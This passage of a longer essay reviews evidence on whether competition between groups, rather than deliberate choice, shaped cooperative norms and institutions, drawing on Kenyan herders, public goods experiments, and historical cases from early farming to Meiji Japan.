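Handley and Mathew also tested a prediction about the content of norms. If competition between culturally different groups has shaped norms of cooperation, people should feel more obliged to help strangers from culturally similar groups than strangers from dissimilar ones.

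The four peoples suit the test because they have no central rulers and compete for pasture, water and livestock. Handley and Mathew used 16 short stories. In some, a character chose whether to help a stranger, for example by sharing a well, and in others, whether to harm one. For some participants the stranger in every story came from the character's own clan, for others from another clan of the same people, and for others from a different people. Participants said whether the character had acted rightly.

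Participants approved of cooperation less as cultural difference grew. When cultural difference (F) rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a participant would endorse the cooperative act nearly halved. The pattern appeared in all 15 subpopulations and in every story. It was weakest where the stranger was a hungry woman who needed relief food or an injured man on his way to hospital. Participants approved least of trusting a stranger to sell a cow in town and bring back the money.

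The result fits the theory, but the study's design makes it hard to attribute the result to cultural difference in particular. Nearly all participants whose stories involved another people received the same value of F, an average over all six pairs of peoples. The analysis therefore mainly contrasts one's own people with outsiders, and almost any account of ethnic loyalty predicts that people will favour their own.

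Geography is another difficulty, because the most different groups were generally also the farthest apart. The correlation between F and distance was 0.93. Distance had no significant effect once the analysis included F, but two measures so closely correlated are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew answer that differences in raiding norms predicted cooperation best and had the weakest correlation with distance, at 0.63. They also say that they could not have predicted which norms would matter most, so this needs a new test elsewhere.

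Peace may also make peoples more culturally alike, because they can marry, trade and learn from one another. A survey taken at one time cannot rule this out. Cultural differences do not always lead to hostility, either. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, a review of friendly relations between groups, cites the Kenyan result as support for the theory but also describes neighbouring groups of bonobos that tolerate one another despite having different cultural preferences for prey.

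The Kenyan evidence on raiding bears most directly on whether people choose their norms. In one Turkana area, raids cause about half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders periodically try to negotiate peace. Yet Turkana norms encourage raids on other peoples while forbidding them against nearly a million fellow Turkana. Handley and Mathew argue that if people simply designed norms for their own benefit, they would have extended the ban to neighbouring peoples.

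Another possible explanation is that each people keeps raiding because it cannot trust the other to stop, even if both would prefer peace. Turkana can punish a Turkana who raids the wrong herd, but they may not be able to punish a Samburu in the same way. Competition could then sustain raiding even if groups with raiding norms had never replaced groups without them.

The Rendille are an exception, since they endorsed cooperation with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, although the clan is culturally closer to them. They are fewer and militarily weaker than the Samburu and depend on their goodwill. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have settled on this norm through deliberation. If so, people did decide on it, but it is not a clear case of a chosen value in the strict sense, because competition would have favoured the same norm if a small people that kept raiding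 a stronger neighbour was unlikely to last.

### Villages that differ under one set of norms

Much of the case for culture rests on differences between societies in economic games, in which people divide or pool real goods. Researchers ran one such game, the ultimatum game, with the Sukuma and the Pimbwe, two peoples who live in the same Tanzanian village. One player proposes how to share a sum, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. According to Richerson and colleagues, the Sukuma made some of the highest average offers ever measured, while the Pimbwe made low ones. The Sukuma are expanding, and they have an elaborate institution of village governance that the Pimbwe lack. Because the two peoples share a village, local conditions are less likely to explain these differences than they would be for two distant societies. But this is only one pair of peoples, and the games cannot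 show that the institution caused the expansion.

In 2011, Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace challenged this way of interpreting games. They found large differences in cooperation between villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of India. Norms shared by a whole people cannot explain differences among its villages, so Lamba and Mace pointed instead to demography and ecology, such as village population. A researcher who samples one village from each of two peoples may therefore mistake a difference between villages for a difference between cultures.

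Henrich, Richerson and colleagues (2012) replied that these findings extend rather than contradict their earlier work, in which they had already reported that behaviour varies between communities and contexts. They also pointed out that some differences between the villages persisted across games and could not be traced to the individuals who lived there. Those differences could come from local norms or from something else that villagers share, such as a poor water supply, and the games do not separate the two. The researchers defend the idea that communities differ as communities, but they do not show that the differences arose through competition.

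Evidence from other places also suggests that the way people live affects how they cooperate. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* reports that among the Agta, hunter-gatherers of the Philippines, how long the members of a camp stay together predicts how they cooperate. People who expect to meet the same neighbours next month have a reason to share with them now, whatever the norm. The study also found that choices in its game, where players knew who would receive what they gave, matched cooperation in daily life. Earlier games with anonymous partners had matched real behaviour poorly in small-scale societies, which weakens the evidence from such games on both sides of the dispute.

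Marriage customs complicate the contrast between culture and circumstances. *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations* covers games played by 720 people in 36 villages, which differed in how many women leave home when they marry. Where people move less, they live among more relatives, which in theory could increase either cooperation or rivalry between kin. Cooperation varied with these patterns of movement. But whether a bride moves to her husband's village is itself a matter of custom, so a norm about marriage can affect cooperation by changing who lives together, even if nobody has a norm about cooperation.

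Most of the supporting cases from small-scale societies involve peoples who fight or displace one another. In *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca*, Gomila studied two regions where many ethnic groups live side by side. The fieldwork did not support two of the theory's central predictions, including that the cultural group is the unit that evolves. The theory may apply only where groups have sharper boundaries than they do in these regions, which would limit it to a narrower range of human societies than Richerson and colleagues suggest.

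### Whether surviving norms bear the marks of competition

The fifth question, about adaptations for cooperation, is the hardest to answer with field data. Norms that help a group are common, as cultural group selection predicts. But people who design rules for their own benefit would also produce such norms, since they live in the group.

Harmful and pointless norms might be more informative. Smith cites a survey of 60 cultures that found that all of them considered much the same behaviour moral, including helping relatives, returning favours and being brave. This fits poorly with the idea that punishment can sustain almost any norm. But Smith grants that groups with worse norms may already have disappeared. Ethnographers can interview only members of surviving groups, so a survey of living cultures would look much the same whether people had avoided bad norms from the start or competition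 had removed them.

Handley and Mathew acknowledge a similar limit in their data. Competition may have produced the herders' norms directly, or it may have shaped human psychology in the distant past so that people now readily invent norms that favour their own cultural group. Both histories would produce the same questionnaire answers.

Records of groups over time can separate explanations that a single survey cannot. Smith gives the example of groundwater management in California, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented. Water users in one area negotiated rules to stop over-pumping, without competition from another group. Surrounding districts later borrowed and adapted the rules. The first step was deliberate design, and the second could count as cultural group selection through imitation. A researcher who arrived after both steps would have found similar rules in every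 district and could not have told which district had invented them.

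## What experiments with competing groups found

Experimenters can watch a norm spread from the first round, knowing what each player could see and stood to gain, whereas field researchers usually arrive after it has spread. Most of these experiments use a *public goods game*. Each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter enlarges the pool and divides it equally among the group, regardless of what each member put in. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own money.

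### Moving to the group that punishes

In 2006 Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players choose between a version of this game with punishment and one without. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment exactly in seven European labs. Twelve people play for 30 rounds, joining one of the two groups each round. Each player receives 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the experimenter multiplies the contributions by 1.6. Everyone then gets another 20 tokens. Members of the group with punishment see what the others contributed and can spend these tokens to reward or punish them. Each token spent adds one token to another player's earnings or removes three. From the second round on, players see each group's average earnings so far before choosing a group.

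Suppose all twelve players are in the group with punishment, and one contributes nothing while the rest contribute everything. The free rider earns about 69 tokens and the others about 49. Six tokens of punishment bring the free rider down to 51, just below the 52 that contributing everything would have earned. If the other eleven players split the punishment equally, each pays about half a token.

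| | 2006, first round | 2006, last round | Seven labs, first round | Seven labs, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players choosing the group with punishment | 37% | 93% | 53–69% | 64–97% |
| Average contribution with punishment | 13.0 | 19.3 | 7.4–11.2 | 10.7–19.8 |
| Average contribution without | 7.2 | 3.2 | 5.8–7.3 | 1.3–3.4 |
| Average earnings with punishment | 39.2 | 51.4 | 33.1–36.3 | 42.6–50.6 |
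| Average earnings without | 44.3 | 41.9 | 43.5–44.6 | 40.8–42.0 |

The 2006 result looks like a clear case of selection by migration overriding what people first wanted. Nearly two thirds of the players avoided punishment at the start, and a vote in the first round would have rejected it. According to the original abstract, quoted in Bownds (2006), people moved to the group with punishment "despite initial aversion".

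That aversion did not replicate. In all seven new labs, more than half the players chose the group with punishment at the start, although the majority was statistically clear only in Valencia and Zurich. The end result replicated better, with five labs meeting all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. Oxford and Warsaw did not meet them all, because earnings with punishment were not significantly higher there, and in Oxford only 64 per cent of players ended up in the group with punishment. The advantage of punishment is therefore well established in this game, but the evidence that an initial majority against it reverses comes from 84 players in one lab.

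Even in the 2006 experiment, the players may have changed a guess about earnings rather than given up a value. They had never played before, and those who avoided punishment may have expected to earn more without it. A player who thought punishment wrong and avoided it even at a loss would be a better example of someone keeping a value under pressure, but the experiment did not identify such players.

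If the experimenters had closed the poorer group before the fifth round, punishment would usually have disappeared. In those early rounds, the group with punishment earned less on average in the original experiment and in every replication. Punishment survived because enough people stayed in or joined that group while it was still earning less, and because some of the high contributors, about a fifth of them in 2006, were willing to pay to punish.

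### Competition between firms and between pairs

Competition may also change behaviour without anyone changing groups. In *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality* (2018), Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele asked whether people whose firms face more competition trust others more. They measured trust with a standard survey question about whether people can generally be trusted.

Among 614 American workers, trust was higher in industries where the fifty largest firms had a smaller share of sales. Where that share was 10 percentage points smaller, workers were 1.9 percentage points more likely to trust others. But trusting people might prefer such industries, so Francois and colleagues also studied a change that workers had not chosen. From the 1970s, American states lifted restrictions on banks at different times, which made credit easier to get and led more firms to open and close. Trust barely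 moved for three years after a state's reform and then rose. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 1.6 percentage points a year.

The German data track individual workers across 9,103 observations. Workers' trust tended to rise when they moved to a more competitive industry and fall when they moved to a less competitive one. Workers who had recently become more trusting were no more likely to move to a competitive industry, which counts against the idea that trust caused the moves.

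The laboratory test involved 180 people in Paris, who played 19 rounds in pairs with a new partner each time. Each player had 10 euros, and the experimenters multiplied contributions to the pair's pool by 1.5. In the competitive version, a pair received its pool only if it had contributed at least as much as a rival pair. The median contribution without competition started at about 2 euros and fell below 1. With competition, it started just under 5 euros and soon rose above 6, where it stayed until the last round. Afterwards, 67 per cent of the players who had competed said that people can be trusted, compared with 51 per cent of the others.

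Higher contributions are to be expected, because the contest changed the payoffs. In the ordinary game, a player gets back only 75 cents of each euro contributed. In the contest, if everyone else contributes 10 euros, a player who contributes 9 loses the whole pool and ends up with 1 euro instead of 15. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports a similar rise in cooperation and gives the same explanation, that competition between groups aligns each member's interest with the group's. No group in the Paris game disappeared or adopted another group's norm, so the players were responding to competition rather than undergoing selection.

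The rise in trust is harder to explain with incentives. A generous rival raised a player's trust as much as a generous partner did, even though the rival's generosity made the player more likely to lose. Francois and colleagues infer that players were learning what other people are like. If employees learn from colleagues in the same way, competition could spread a cooperative norm inside firms even when no firm fails.

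However, trust is an imperfect measure of such a norm. In *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness* (Liu, Lin and Xin, 2014), acquaintances played an investment game. Players trusted more when they competed for rewards, whether against members of their own group or against another group, but those competing within their own group became less trustworthy. Colleagues competing for a promotion may therefore say they trust people while becoming less trustworthy to one another. The Paris contest was also even. In *Competition and Trust*, Francois and Sangnier registered a further experiment with unequal contests, expecting that a disadvantage might weaken the effect.

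In another experiment, reported in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Eckel, Fatas and colleagues, 2016), the lowest-earning groups had to stop playing, and contributions became very high. Some of this may again be a response to the threat of elimination. *The Inter-Group Comparison* (Böhm and Rockenbach, 2013) found that even without a threat, players contributed more when they could see how another group was doing. A rise in cooperation among competing groups is therefore weak evidence of selection unless the experiment also tracks which norms survive and who adopts them.

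### Repeated dealings combined with group competition

People in real groups also deal with the same neighbours repeatedly, which could sustain cooperation without any rival group. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated dealings and group competition separately and together in computer simulations, then compared the results with how people played a game in Papua New Guinea.

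The simulated populations had 40 groups of 24 players. One player gave part of an endowment to another, who could give something back, and each gift doubled in value. Repeated dealings alone sustained cooperation only when the simulation restricted how players could respond. Cooperation collapsed once players could use *ambiguous reciprocity*, giving more than they received from a stingy partner and less than they received from a generous one. For example, an ambiguous reciprocator might answer a gift of 2 with 4 and a gift of 9 with 7. Such players could invade a generous population, and players who always gave back less than they got then displaced them.

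Group competition alone also failed under most conditions. It worked only when relatively few people migrated, the richer group was very likely to win, and the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until the contest. If people migrated just before the contest, they took those gains with them.

With both mechanisms present, cooperation evolved under a much wider range of conditions, often at levels well above the sum of those each mechanism produced alone. Only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies lay between groups, a share the models call F. Under the models' condition for a costly norm, an F that low would require a net group benefit of 13 to 24 times the individual cost. Cooperation didn't need such a large benefit here because repeated dealings had already made it nearly self-sustaining. Competition between groups only had to keep it from collapsing, so it worked as equilibrium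 selection.

In the Papua New Guinea experiment, members of two farming peoples, the Ngenika and the Perepka, played once and anonymously, knowing only which people their partner belonged to. Each had 5 kina, about half a high daily wage for a labourer. Players were more generous to their own people from the start. When answering a gift, they tended to raise the level of giving with their own people and lower it with outsiders. The experiment did not vary repetition or competition, but only the simulations that combined the two reliably produced this pattern.

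The match supports the combined explanation, but it is indirect evidence about the past. People who had learned a present-day norm of favouring their own side might play the same way. The two peoples lived about 30 kilometres apart and remembered no hostilities, so recent fighting between them cannot easily explain the result.

### Copying the person who earns most

Contributions usually fall over the course of a public goods game. One explanation is that players learn that contributing does not pay. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West) compared 237 published games and found that this kind of learning best explained how fast contributions fell. A later experiment with 616 Swiss participants, *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022),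 separated information about a player's own earnings from information about what others contributed. It concluded that learning from earnings mattered more than a wish to match other people's contributions.

In further experiments by Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues, information about other players never raised cooperation and usually lowered it. Cooperation was lowest when players could see how successful individuals behaved, because they preferred to copy those individuals, who contributed less, rather than the common behaviour. In another of these experiments, with 489 participants, people were also keener to learn about successful behaviour than common behaviour.

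van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015), in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, showed what this does to a whole group. They first observed 200 people to see whether each preferred to look at others' earnings or only at what others were doing. A month later they put 160 of them into groups of five, most of them sorted by this preference. Both kinds of group started with about 35 per cent of players cooperating. Over 20 rounds, the groups that watched earnings cooperated less and, as a result, earned less on average than the groups that watched behaviour.

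The payoffs in the migration experiment show how these results can hold even though people in that experiment who could see earnings ended up in a highly cooperative group. The table gives earnings in a group of twelve without punishment, where each member contributes either all 20 tokens or none.

| Members who contribute | A contributor earns | A free rider earns | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
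| All twelve | 52 | – | 52 |
| Six | 36 | 56 | 46 |
| None | – | 40 | 40 |

Inside the mixed group, free riders earn 20 tokens more than contributors, so copying the group's best earner spreads free riding. But the group in which everybody contributes has higher average earnings, so copying the more successful group spreads cooperation.

But the highest figure in the table, 56, belongs to a free rider in a mixed group, so anyone who copies the most successful person in any group will copy free riding. Similarly, a rich swindler from a badly run town may look like a better model than a modestly prosperous shopkeeper from a well-run one. Imitation between groups favours cooperation only if people compare whole groups, or if something such as punishment has already made free riding unprofitable. Players in the migration experiment saw the averages for both groups, while those in the groups of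 five saw only their fellow members' earnings.

### How far people conform

The evidence for conformist learning in cooperation games is weak. In an experiment by van den Berg and colleagues, players who watched others' behaviour did not simply follow the majority. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to continue if many others had cooperated. But those who had just acted selfishly switched to cooperation about 35 per cent of the time, however many cooperators they saw.

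*Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour*, an online experiment, found that copying high earners explained people's contributions better than conformity or copying prestigious people did. The effect was small compared with people's general tendency to cooperate. In *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012) invited zoo visitors to answer questions on cards by writing or drawing, and varied the proportion of each already on display. Visitors followed the mix only weakly or in proportion to it. In models, proportional copying does not make groups more uniform internally or more different from one another.

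Conformist learning does appear in some tasks. In experiments with 585 people, *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (Toyokawa and Gaissmaier, 2022) found that conformist influence helped groups overcome a bias against worthwhile risks. However, the players had no reason to exploit one another, and the theory depends most on conformity when personal and group interests conflict.

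Social learning also differs between societies. According to *Societal background influences social learning in cooperative decision making*, British participants tended to cooperate only if enough of their peers did, whereas Chinese participants were more inclined to copy behaviour that paid better. An experiment in one country therefore cannot show how people in general learn to cooperate.

The weakness of this evidence counts most against the maladaptive version of cultural group selection, in which people keep cooperating against their own interests because they copy the majority. It counts less against explanations based on punishment, because in the migration experiment punishment made contributing worthwhile even for players who felt no urge to conform.

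### What the experimenters fixed in advance

The experimenters chose how strong punishment would be in the migration experiment. If each token spent on punishment removed one token from a free rider instead of three, punishers in the earlier example would have to spend 18 tokens rather than six to make contributing the better choice. Lo Iacono and colleagues describe the original values as rather arbitrary and ask how expensive punishment could become before its advantage disappeared. Players could also change groups every round without paying, whereas a real migrant may have to leave behind a home, a job and a language.

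The stakes were small too, and larger ones may change behaviour. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) studied a British game show in which two finalists each chose whether to share a jackpot or try to take it all. They cooperated less when more money was at stake. Game-show contestants are an unusual sample, but the result gives some reason to doubt that the cooperation seen in the laboratory would continue when a great deal depends on it.

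Nineteen or thirty rounds are also few for testing a theory about norms that outlast the people who hold them. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, came closer to such a test by running a public goods game through successive generations of ten students. In one version, each generation left written advice for the next, and in another, some players stayed on. Groups became better at coordinating punishment over the generations. This is direct evidence that a useful practice can build up through teaching, but not that competition between groups selected it.

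Players in the migration experiment could choose between two sets of rules but could not write their own. They had no way to agree on a fixed fine, as a fishing village might, or to decide together which group to join. The experiment therefore measured how people choose between institutions they cannot redesign. It did not test how often they would make these decisions by agreement if they could.

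## How competition spread institutions that few people chose

The players in these experiments risked a few euros, but over the past ten thousand years whole peoples have lost their land or their independence to neighbours who organised themselves differently. These historical cases let us study competition with much higher stakes, but they have no control group and often no record of what people wanted.

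### Farming

Once the climate had settled after the last Ice Age, people in about a dozen regions independently began to farm. According to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, the population then grew rapidly in many of these societies, and in most of them wealth became more unequal as people relied more on producing food. Assadi notes that early farmers were also worse nourished than foragers and had more disease.

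Farming still spread, because it gets more food from the same land. Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, and a fifth of any community can fight. The farmers can then send 200 people against 20 foragers, who would lose despite their better health. Foragers who prefer their own way of life can keep it only while their neighbours keep it too. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Stone Age people had no way to agree on a different outcome across a continent. Assadi therefore rejects Jared Diamond's description of farming as humanity's worst mistake, arguing that nobody chose it for humanity.

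What people wanted is harder to establish, because skeletons preserve evidence of diet and disease but not of preferences. Some foragers may have valued stored grain, a permanent house or more children enough to put up with worse health. The change was also gradual. A family that sowed a little wild cereal after a bad season made a small, sensible decision, and its descendants may have become too numerous to live by foraging before anyone noticed the harm. Assadi is probably right that most people would not have chosen the destruction of the foraging life, but this is an inference from their health, not from any record they left.

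Archaeologists long disputed whether farmers replaced foragers or foragers took up farming. Ancient DNA has largely settled the question for Europe, where the first farmers in most regions descended mainly from people who had come from Anatolia, in present-day Turkey. But in Anatolia, the first farmers descended largely from local foragers.

Farmers could have replaced foragers without violence. If a region starts with 1,000 of each, and the farmers increase by 1 per cent a year while the foragers' numbers stay the same, farmers make up 95 per cent of the population after 300 years. The foragers' wishes hardly affect that outcome. Where foragers took up farming, each band chose to do so, but we can't tell from DNA whether they liked growing grain or had lost their best hunting grounds to farmers.

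### War and the growth of large states

Large states need norms and institutions that hold millions of people together, such as trust in people of other ethnic groups or government by professional officials. These put the smaller groups inside the state at a disadvantage. An ethnic group whose members help only their own can easily exploit one whose members trust everyone. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) used a simulation in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* to test whether war could have spread such norms anyway.

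The model divides Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres across. Each farming square starts as an independent community, which rarely gains one of these norms and easily loses it. If the yearly chance of gaining a norm were 1 in 10,000 and the chance of losing it 20 in 10,000, only about 5 per cent of communities would have it at any time.

War, by contrast, favours states with more of these norms. A state's power is 1 + βUS, where S is its size in squares, U is the average number of these norms per square and β is a constant. An attacker with power A beats a defender with power D with probability (A − D)/(A + D), and never wins if it is weaker. If β is 1 and two states have ten squares each, one averaging three norms and the other averaging one, their powers are 31 and 11. The first then wins 48 per cent of its attacks on the second, and the second wins none of its attacks on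 the first.

The winner annexes the square it attacked, and the people there may adopt its norms, whether or not those norms help large states. They are more likely to adopt them if the attackers have advanced military technology, such as chariots and cavalry, which spreads outwards from the Eurasian steppe. Mountains help defenders and make conquered people less likely to change their norms.

Turchin and colleagues compared the simulation's results with maps of every state larger than about 100,000 square kilometres between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. They then removed parts of the simulation to see which ones mattered.

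| Version of the simulation | Variation in the historical map that it explains |
|---|---|
| Full version | 65% |
| Mountains make no difference | 48% |
| Military technology starts in random places | 17% |
| Military technology has no effect on whether conquered people change their norms | 16% |

The full version of the simulation is a good match for where and when large states formed. It is weaker evidence about norms, because the maps show only territory and the norms exist only in the simulation. Norms can spread between the simulated communities only through conquest, so the simulation doesn't compare conquest with imitation or migration.

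Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues later used records of institutions as well as territory in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022). They drew on Seshat, a databank of 373 past societies in 35 regions, and tested 17 possible causes of growth, including irrigation, trade, class divisions and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, in more than 100,000 combinations. For each combination, they checked how well conditions in one century predicted a society's size, levels of hierarchy and sophistication of government in the next, allowing for the society's existing level on each measure.

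Only farming and war predicted all three consistently. The strongest predictor was the arrival of iron and cavalry. The equation for size was:

**next S = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16C**

Here S is a society's present size on a scale where each unit is a tenfold increase, A is the farming yield in tonnes per hectare, and L is the number of years since farming began. C is 0 without iron and cavalry and 2 with both. For a society with a yield of 1 tonne and 3,000 years of farming, S settles at about 4.6 without iron and cavalry and at 6.0 with them, roughly a 25-fold increase in size. About two thirds of the rise in S comes in the first four centuries. Historically, empires of more than a million square kilometres appeared in the major regions of Eurasia three or four centuries after cavalry.

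Large states probably did not give rise to cavalry, since stateless people on the steppe invented it. But horses also carry supplies and orders, so they could have enlarged states without spreading any norm. Turchin and colleagues themselves attribute the small extent of the Aztec Empire, less than 30,000 square kilometres, mainly to the need to move troops and supplies on foot. The data also do not show whether institutions spread through conquest or because rulers who feared conquest copied them.

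They also contain little about what people wanted. Hawaii is one of the clearer cases. Several chiefdoms shared the islands until the ruler Kamehameha I used newly arrived Western weapons to unite the whole archipelago. Kamehameha evidently wanted a single kingdom, but the chiefs who lost their independence presumably did not.

### Leagues of cities and territorial states

Around 1300, it was not obvious that kingdoms would prevail over Europe's city-states and leagues of towns. Even in the mid-fifteenth century, Venice and its mainland territories took in 60 per cent more revenue than France. The Hanseatic League, an alliance of 160 to 200 trading towns, controlled most of northern Europe's trade and fought wars against Denmark and England. Yet by about 1650 territorial states had displaced the leagues, and the city-states were in decline. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International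 Relations*, attributes this to how the rivals were organised.

The League could not stop its members from free riding. Common weights and coins would have helped trade, but each town profited from keeping its own, and no authority could overrule the towns. The French kings, by contrast, cut the number of mints in their realm from about 300 to 30 by the early fourteenth century.

The same weakness made the League an unreliable partner, whereas a king could make an agreement and hold his subjects to it. In 1437 the Prussian towns refused to sign a peace treaty with England, but the League still demanded the treaty's benefits for them. In the sixteenth century, English negotiators asked for a list of member towns so they would know which ships could claim trading privileges, but the League refused.

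In this case, norms spread by all three routes. Territorial rulers encroached on some towns' independence. German princes copied the administration of successful states. Other towns left the League to gain a ruler's protection or to become small states themselves.

Existing states were also part of the selective pressure on leagues and other rivals, because they decided whom to recognise. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes would not accept the Hanseatic League as a party, but they let Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck take part as individual cities. Spruyt uses recognition to explain why some tiny states lasted into the nineteenth century. They could not have defeated France, but they had borders and a government that could make binding promises, so other states were willing to deal with them.

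Merchants wanted predictable courts and coinage, and kings wanted revenue. Neither had to plan a continent of sovereign states to pursue those aims. The result was less clearly unchosen in Assadi's sense, because kings were already among the dominant actors in 1300 and might well have voted for it, although the pope, the emperor and many feudal lords would have voted against it.

### Whether war selected states at all

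In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors*, Spruyt rejects the familiar claim that states won because they were larger and better at war. The political scientist J. C. Sharman (2020) goes further on war, arguing in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans had no general military superiority over other civilisations in the early modern period. According to a review of the book in the Asian Review of Books, until well into the eighteenth century Europeans held at most some coastal ports outside the Americas, often with the permission of local rulers. An earlier article, *Myths of military revolution*, points out that European expeditions lacked the features that supposedly made European armies superior at home. They succeeded by finding local allies and deferring to powerful Asian and African states.

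Sharman also objects that selection through war was too weak and too slow to produce well-adapted states. States seldom disappear, so replacement is slow. Imitation is unreliable because a victory may have owed more to weather, disease or an ally than to the winner's institutions, and rulers may copy features of a victorious army that did not help it win, such as its uniforms.

This objection counts against one part of the Seshat study. Turchin and colleagues attribute Europe's colonial empires to gunpowder, after a lag of 300 to 400 years much like the one after cavalry. If Sharman is right, guns brought Europeans little territory in Asia or Africa during most of that time, and by the end of it Europe was industrialising. Over several centuries, many other causes could have contributed to the empires. The objection is weaker against Spruyt's argument, which depends on trade and treaties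 as much as on battles, and it does not address the ancient empires that followed cavalry.

### Meiji Japan

Japan offers better evidence of what leaders wanted, because they wrote it down. In 1853 Americans arrived in warships and demanded that Japan open to trade. The Tokugawa government, which had long limited firearms, gave in. In treaties signed in 1858 it surrendered control of tariffs and exempted foreigners from Japanese courts.

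Many of the men who overthrew that government in 1868 had first wanted to expel the foreigners. Western navies had heavily bombarded two of their home domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, during clashes in 1863 and 1864. Once in power under the emperor Meiji, the new leaders set out to copy Western countries. They abolished the feudal domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873. Leading ministers spent almost two years touring America and Europe to compare institutions. They modelled the navy on Britain's and the army first on France's and then on Germany's, and the constitution of 1889 drew heavily on Prussia's.

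This imitation was deliberate, and Japan's leaders could choose which country to copy. They had much less choice about whether to build a centralised state with a modern army, because they expected Japan to lose its independence without one. Conscription also ended the military privileges of the samurai, the class most of the leaders belonged to. Samurai rebels in Satsuma fought the change in 1877, and an army of conscripts defeated them.

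Some of the borrowing had little to do with battle. Western governments would not give up their treaty privileges until Japan had courts and legal codes they regarded as civilised, so Japan adopted such codes. As with the Hanseatic League, recognition by established states acted as a selective pressure. In 1876 Japan applied the same pressure to Korea, threatening force to obtain an unequal treaty of its own.

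### Firms

Firms fail far more often than states, so selection among them should be easier to see. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition could make firms look well planned even if none of them had planned well. He imagined travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. If only one road has petrol stations, anyone who knows which one can predict where the travellers will be later, without assuming that any of them chose wisely.

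A firm survives if it makes enough profit, even if it could have made more. Alchian accepted that managers also experiment and copy successful firms. But if firms can survive without foresight, a practice being common among survivors does not show that managers understood it or adopted it for the reason it helps. The practice may not help at all, since a profitable firm can survive with some useless habits.

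In articles published in 1977 and 1984, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organisations mostly die and make way for others rather than adapt. Customers and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably, and reliable performance requires fixed routines, which are hard to change. A firm that reorganises its core work becomes less reliable for a time and so more likely to fail. Critics reply that managers often reorganise successfully, and research on particular industries has produced mixed results.

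With good records, researchers can measure how much each process contributes. Suppose 20 of a city's 100 bakeries sell online. Ten years later the city again has 100 bakeries, and 60 sell online. If 30 offline bakeries closed and new ones that sell online took their places, while 10 others switched, replacement accounts for three quarters of the rise and adaptation for one quarter. Replacement and adaptation correspond to the two terms of the Price equation, change between groups and change within them. Replacement can still involve choice, since the founders of the 30 new bakeries all chose to sell online, perhaps because they had seen which older ones were closing.

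### Telling selection from choice, chance and common cause

Historians can rarely count cases in this way. Japan copied Western institutions and stayed independent. Siam also stayed independent, with a much weaker army, partly because Britain and France each found it useful as a buffer. China bought modern warships and lost to Japan in 1895. Japan's reforms probably helped it, but comparing three countries cannot show how much.

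It may also be unclear what has survived. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* points out that the members of a society can come to depend on one another without the society reproducing as an organism does. Lübeck outlived the Hanseatic League by centuries, so whether a historian finds an extinction depends on whether they count towns or leagues.

Chance is a poor explanation when the same change happens repeatedly in places that had no contact, as when farming began separately a dozen times. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies have often lost complexity but have gained it more often, which suggests a persistent force toward greater complexity. That force could be selection, or it could be people solving similar problems in similar ways.

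Chance may still determine where a change begins. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, found that a simulation of Old World empires matched the record only when it included several advances in farming and military efficiency in particular regions. A state may also fall without a better-organised rival removing it. Nyman, Ormerod and Bentley (2023), in *A Simple Model of the Rise and Fall of Civilizations*, propose that states form and dissolve through the same processes of innovation.

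Two things may also rise together because a third drives both. Checking which came first can help rule this out, as can including the suspected third factor in the analysis. For example, belief in punishing gods, which some researchers thought had helped societies grow, did not reliably predict growth in the Seshat study once the analysis included war and farming. But researchers can include only factors that somebody has measured. An earlier analysis that Turchin and colleagues cite found that military technology advanced faster near the main routes across Africa and Eurasia. Those routes could also have carried ideas about taxation and record-keeping, in which case contact with other societies would explain some of what the Seshat study attributes to war.

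Choice is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because people nearly always make some decision along the way. The useful evidence is what they wanted before the pressure began. Early farmers left no such evidence, and the variables in the Seshat study describe institutions rather than the wishes of the people who lived under them. The towns that left the Hanseatic League did so willingly, but only after the growth of territorial states had made membership less valuable. Japan comes closest to providing this evidence, since its new leaders had opposed the foreigners before they copied them, but nobody can observe what they would have built if the warships had not come. A government that gave up a military advantage while its rivals could still use it would provide clearer evidence of choice.

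## When states gave up an advantage on purpose

Governments have occasionally given up a profitable trade or a useful weapon while other governments remained free to keep it. Such a decision is a hard test of the value behind it only if the government loses a lot by sticking to it and rivals can take advantage.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

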